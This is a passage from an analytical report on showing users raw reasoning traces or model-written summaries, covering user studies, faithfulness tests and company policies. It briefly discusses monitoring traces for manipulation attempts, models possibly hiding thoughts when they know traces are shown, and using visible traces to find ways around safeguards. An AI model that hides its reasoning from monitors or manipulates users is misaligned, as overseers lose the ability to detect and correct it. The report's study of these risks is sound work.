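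| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The reasoning fits the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Raw traces had the worst ratings on every measure. They differed from summaries by a statistically significant amount on all the ratings of the reasoning, and on effort and frustration, but not on mental demand (p = 0.055). At least some of the "medians" are probably averages, because participants rated mental demand once, in whole numbers, and the median of 25 such ratings would have to be a whole number.

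The ratings for missing steps show why such results should be interpreted with care. A summary of fewer than 100 words leaves out most of a long trace, yet participants who read summaries reported fewer gaps than those who read the full traces. They may have meant gaps in the argument rather than missing text. But they couldn't have known what the summaries omitted, because they never saw the traces. The experiment with planted flaws also found that readers are poor at noticing omissions.

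The ratings also don't measure how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers kept only traces that led R1 to a correct answer, and they didn't ask participants to judge whether the answers were right. A summary that made every answer look correct could have earned the same ratings. Palod and colleagues' experiment, which included wrong answers, gave no clear evidence that people judge answers better with a summary than with the full trace.

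Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small models on each kind of text. Raw traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, even though people liked them least. This is a good reason to train models on one kind of text and show users another. It doesn't show that users should see a summary, since they rated the verified traces higher on most questions.

### Testing a summary against its trace

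A summary is faithful to its trace if it accurately describes what the trace contains, even if the trace itself is not faithful to the model. Four tests cover most of what can go wrong, and the table applies them to the summary of the cyclist trace.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Does it cover the main ideas? | Partly. It has the speeds, the method and the answer, but no travel times. |
| Does it add anything? | Yes. "Because" presents a guess as a justification. |
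| Does it keep doubts and abandoned attempts? | No. |
| Would a second reader reach the same answer from it? | Yes, 12.5 km/h. |

The last test is the easiest to automate, but the summary passes it even though it leaves out the main clue that the answer is wrong. A better summary would be: "Took the mean of the two speeds, 12.5 km/h. Considered dividing 60 km by the total time (2 + 3 hours) but didn't finish, and was unsure which method was right." This is only slightly longer, and it gives readers the numbers they need to finish the division.

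#### Human ratings

Anugraha and colleagues checked summaries against traces on a small scale in *R3*, which used R1's reasoning to train models that grade other models' answers. When an example was longer than 4,096 tokens, GPT-4.1 mini shortened the trace. Five of the paper's authors then rated a sample of the summaries for faithfulness to the original. A 3 meant that the summary kept all the core reasoning, a 2 meant small omissions or changes of emphasis, and a 1 meant that it left out key reasoning or introduced incorrect logic.

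The 84 ratings averaged 2.8, which the researchers take as confirmation of high quality, but a few summaries could still have failed badly. The average would still be 2.8 if 76 summaries received a 3 and the other eight a 1. One annotator must have given the lowest score to three or four of 20 summaries, because those 20 ratings had an average of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8.

The scale also combines omissions and inventions in one number and has no separate rating for doubts that the summary leaves out. An annotator could give the cyclist summary a 2 because it keeps the general logic and the outcome. Reporting how many summaries remove a warning that was in the trace would be more informative for users.

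Newer models' summaries can also omit doubts expressed in the trace. A small comparison in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) includes a summary that presents a value as definite when the model had only tentatively recalled it.

#### A second reader

In the fourth test, a researcher gives a second model the question and the summary, then compares its answer with the original answer. The second model may solve the problem alone, so the researcher also needs to know how it answers without the summary. Limiting how much it can write, as in the experiments on entropy, makes it depend more on the summary.

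A test of fidelity has to use the answer in the trace for comparison, whether or not that answer is correct. The entropy experiments scored correctness instead, which suits the goal of reducing computation but doesn't test fidelity. If a summary of the cyclist trace changed the method without noting the change and gave the correct answer, 12 km/h, it would score well on correctness but misrepresent the trace.

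Even a perfect match doesn't show that a summary helps people judge the answer. Researchers could test that more directly by giving readers summaries of both right and wrong traces and measuring how many errors they find compared with readers of the full text. Some summaries should keep the doubts expressed in the trace and others omit them. Participants in the experiments by Bhambri and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues saw only one style of summary, so it is still unclear whether keeping the doubts would help readers tell right answers from wrong ones or just make them trust all answers less.

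### The benefit of a short text

A summary that leaves out a lot can still show readers with little time more than the full trace would. A 9,000-token trace is roughly 6,750 words, which takes about 28 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment had about two and a half minutes per answer, enough to read a 250-word summary twice or the first 600 words of such a trace.

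Suppose the trace contains one error, equally likely to be anywhere in it. Someone who reads the first 600 words has about a 9% chance of reaching the error. If half of all summaries keep the error visible, someone who reads the summary instead has a 50% chance of seeing it. On these invented figures, the summary is better only for people who would read less than half of the trace. The comparison favours the summary because it assumes that readers recognise the error equally well in both texts. In the trace, a doubt expressed near the error might help them notice it.

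A product can also offer both and link each sentence of the summary to the passage it came from, much as *ReTrace* does with its phases. Readers can then check whatever the summary mentions. The links would not help with the cyclist trace, because no sentence in its summary would link to the travel times of 2 and 3 hours.

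## What deployed products show, and why

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give users summaries of their current commercial models' reasoning instead of the raw traces. Developers building on these models usually have to request even the summaries. DeepSeek still returns the whole trace. Companies that hide traces mostly cite safety, speed and the risk of copying, rather than whether the text helps people judge an answer.

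### From o1 to the models of 2026

OpenAI hid the trace from the start. When it announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* on 12 September 2024, it said that users would see a summary written by a model. DeepSeek showed the trace when it released R1 in January 2025, and in its early documentation it invited developers to "view, display, and distill" the trace. Distilling a trace means training another model on it.

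On 6 February 2025, OpenAI began to show more detailed summaries for o3-mini. In a post included in Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that these still weren't the raw traces. Later that month, Anthropic made the thinking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet visible, but called this a "research preview" and said it would reconsider the decision for future models.

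When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it introduced a smaller model to condense long traces. The company said only about 5% of traces needed this, because the rest were short enough to display in full. Developers who wanted every raw trace could ask its sales team about a "Developer Mode". But in its documentation for the same models, Anthropic said its API, the interface through which other software uses a model, returned a summary. Both statements could be true if the smaller model left short traces almost unchanged. Users would not have known whether they were reading a raw trace or a summary.

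According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, no display setting currently returns the raw trace. Models up to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) return a summary by default. Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and later models return an empty field unless the developer asks for a summary. The table shows what each company's API now provides.

| Company | Default | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answer only | Answer and summary |
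| Anthropic (recent models) | Answer only | Answer and summary, or answer and progress updates |
| Google | Answer only | Answer and summary |
| DeepSeek | Answer and full trace | Answer only, with reasoning switched off |

OpenAI may also require developers to verify their organisation before getting summaries from its latest models. Developers then decide whether to show a summary at once, put it behind a button or leave it out, so two products built on the same model can present its reasoning quite differently.

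Anthropic's progress updates, a test feature from August 2026, let an AI agent write notes between actions for the person watching. For example, the agent might write that it has found the cause of a failed login test and will now edit a file. The API returns a summary of each note. Unlike a reasoning summary, this text is based on something the model wrote for a reader. None of the user experiments described earlier tested anything like it.

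Developers who request a summary don't always get one. According to the Japanese edition of Google's guide, *Gemini の思考*, the summary can be empty if the model did too little reasoning. Faults can have the same effect. In a forum thread called *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary: detailed*, one reply said that OpenAI had reversed the change responsible, but several developers answered that their summaries were still missing. Others reported similar problems with GPT-5.4 in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* and with Gemini 3 Pro Preview in *Missing Gemini thought summaries*. A user who sees no reasoning therefore can't tell whether the model did very little reasoning, the developer hid it or the software failed.

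### Reasons for hiding the trace

OpenAI gave its main reason for hiding traces when it announced o1. It wanted to monitor them for signs of bad behaviour, such as attempts to manipulate the user. That works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI said it could not train the trace to follow its policies or please users. But a trace without such training may contain things the company does not want users to see, so it hid the trace. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage. It acknowledged that hiding traces had disadvantages, and tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

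The weak point in this argument is the link between display and training. Showing a trace doesn't change the model that wrote it. Traces come under pressure only if the company responds to complaints by training models to write more acceptable ones. A company could show traces and refuse to do that, though it would be tempted. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its traces in one language, which is a mild form of the pressure OpenAI wanted to avoid because it affects the wording more than the content.

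Anthropic raised a related worry about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that models might hide some of their thoughts if they learn during training that the thoughts will be shown. The company considered this much more speculative than its other concern, that people could study the visible text to find ways around the model's safeguards.

Competitors could also use traces to train their own models (distillation). Software developer Simon Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* interpreted "competitive advantage" this way, and OpenAI is now more open about it. Its API lets developers pass saved reasoning back to a model in encrypted form, but discards it if they switch to another model family or organisation. OpenAI describes this as one of its "safeguards against distillation".

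Anthropic says that summaries prevent "misuse" but doesn't specify what kind. Several of its recent models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer, and the API labels such a refusal "reasoning_extraction". These refusals would make copying harder, but they would also hinder people looking for ways around the safeguards.

OpenAI's advice on its open-weight gpt-oss models suggests that safety is a real reason for hiding raw traces, not just a cover for commercial secrecy. Anyone can get these models' raw traces, so hiding them from users does little to prevent copying. Yet in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI tells developers not to show raw traces to end users, warning that a trace might contain harmful content or reveal the developer's private instructions to the model. The full-trace group in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment saw the kind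 of text that OpenAI advises against showing.

Anthropic returns no thinking text by default so that the answer starts to appear sooner, since the server doesn't have to send the thinking first. This makes sense for a product that would not have displayed the text anyway.

### Objections from developers

One complaint is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge for every token of reasoning, including those that customers never see. Willison, in *Updated Anthropic model comparison table*, called this frustrating when Anthropic introduced summaries in May 2025. A commenter in a June 2026 Hacker News thread, *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output*, made the same complaint. The charge itself is reasonable, because the company has to pay for the computing whether or not it shows the text. But customers can't check whether the extra tokens did anything useful.

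Hidden traces also make mistakes harder to investigate. Google advises developers to study the summary when a model gives an unexpected response. That can work if the summary includes the cause. Suppose an online shop tells a model to quote prices in euros, but the model quotes dollars. The trace might contain "the customer seems to be American, so dollars", while the summary includes only the fact that the model looked up the price. The developer would then have to guess which instruction to change.

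Developers also cannot let users correct one step of a Claude trace and have the model continue from there. Anthropic sends an encrypted copy of the full reasoning along with the summary. The developer has to return that copy unchanged, and the model resumes from it. Letting users make such corrections would have been one of the better uses for a map of influential steps.

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, objects on principle to showing only a "sanitized" summary. It argues that this is more than a technical choice because it decides whether users and outside auditors can interpret a system. But the two groups need different things. Auditors could read raw traces under a confidentiality agreement, which would reduce the risk of copying. That arrangement wouldn't work for ordinary users, who might not want to read raw traces anyway.

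Armin Ronacher, a developer who writes about software, regrets that companies hide raw traces. But in August 2026 he wrote that the traces of open-weight models can be long and confusing, which is probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see.

### How companies make and describe summaries

OpenAI gave its fullest public description of the process with the o3-mini change. A model reviews the raw trace, removes unsafe content, simplifies complex ideas and can translate the text into the user's language, according to a statement in TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*. Each of these changes could help readers, but simplifying a complex idea can also remove the detail that shows it is wrong. Users cannot see what the model changed, and some complained on X that they still got only a summary.

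Anthropic says that its summaries preserve "the key ideas" and are written by a different model from the one the customer is using. The model that did the reasoning never receives the summary, so the summary's wording cannot influence the answer. Google describes its summaries only as summarised versions of the model's raw thoughts. None of the three guides includes the instructions given to the summarising model, so researchers have to write their own. Palod and colleagues did this when they used GPT-4o mini to imitate what these companies show, and their results may not apply to the real summaries.

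The guides do include examples, and these differ a good deal. In Anthropic's, the question is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary lists three divisions:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147

462 = 3 × 147 + 21

147 = 7 × 21 + 0

A reader can check each line and confirm that the answer is 21. In OpenAI's example, the question is the capital of France. The summary includes a remark that Paris is the well-known answer, the idea of mentioning the city's art and culture, and a decision to be brief. It is several times longer than the answer and contains nothing that a reader could use to check it. It is also written in the first person ("I'm looking at a straightforward question"), so readers may take it for the model's own working. Both questions are easy and the companies chose them, so the examples don't show how well either system summarises a long trace with a mistake in it.

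The companies warn that traces can be unreliable, but not where users are most likely to notice. In the system card for o1, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI said traces "may not be fully legible and faithful in the future or even now". In a research post, Anthropic wrote that nothing guarantees that a trace reflects the model's true reasoning. The guides for developers are more reassuring. Google tells developers that the summary shows how the model "arrived at its conclusion", and Anthropic tells them to read the thinking text to see the model's reasoning. Developers who rely on these guides could easily show users the summary without a warning.

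A product could at least show users how much text is missing. OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens for each answer. If a model used 9,000 tokens and the summary has 300, the product could show that the summary is about 3% as long as the original. This would discourage users from mistaking the summary for the whole trace, though it would not reveal what the summary left out.

The guides also don't report any test of whether summaries help people recognise wrong answers. OpenAI's announcement of o1 describes a test in which people chose which of two models gave the better response, but their choices don't show whether o1's summaries helped anyone judge its responses.

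### How often people read the reasoning

Researchers put the reasoning in front of participants in the trust experiments, but people can ignore it in ordinary use, and some probably do. One developer in the forum thread on missing o3 summaries asked whether anyone could read the reasoning behind very large outputs, and said they would never get anything done if they tried. Another replied that the summaries were for a product's customers. This developer didn't expect every customer to inspect them carefully, but thought openness mattered, particularly to people sceptical of AI.

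These are two people's opinions, so they can't show how often users open or read the reasoning. But they suggest that a summary can serve a purpose without being read, because its presence may reassure sceptical customers. The reassurance would be a problem if it were equally strong for right and wrong answers.

Product logs could record how often people open a summary, how long they keep it open, and whether they open it more often for some kinds of question. The open rate matters because the average effect across all users is smaller than the effect measured in an experiment when few people read the text. Suppose a summary makes its readers 10 percentage points more likely to accept wrong answers and has no effect on other users. If 5% of users open it, acceptance of wrong answers rises by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 percentage points across all users.

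It is much harder to learn from logs how reading the reasoning affects users, because they choose when to read it. In a hypothetical case, a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Users open the reasoning for 90 of the right answers, and for 60 of the wrong ones because something about them looks odd.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning opened | 90 | 60 | 40% |
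| Reasoning not opened | 810 | 40 | 4.7% |

Users would probably reject more answers in the first row than in the second. A company might conclude that the reasoning makes people more critical, even if they were already suspicious before opening it. Real logs also usually don't show which answers were wrong.

An experiment solves both problems by using questions with known answers and randomly choosing who sees the reasoning. But participants work on unfamiliar tasks for a small payment, and they know they are being studied. They may read more carefully than someone who wants a quick answer, or less carefully than someone about to act on one. Interviews can help explain such differences, for instance by revealing that people open the reasoning to check whether the model understood the question, not to look for errors. People remember their own habits less reliably, so their estimates of how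 often they read the reasoning need checking against logs.

Changes to a product sometimes come close to an experiment. When a fault removed OpenAI's summaries, some users lost them without choosing to, so the company could have compared how often people questioned answers before and during the fault. It would have needed to account for the fault being more common in long conversations where the model used other software, because people may check answers differently in those.

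A company could get better evidence by showing summaries to a random half of its users and hiding them from the other half. This would work well for programming, because automatic tests can often show whether code works. The company could measure how often each group accepted code that later failed its tests and rejected code that passed.
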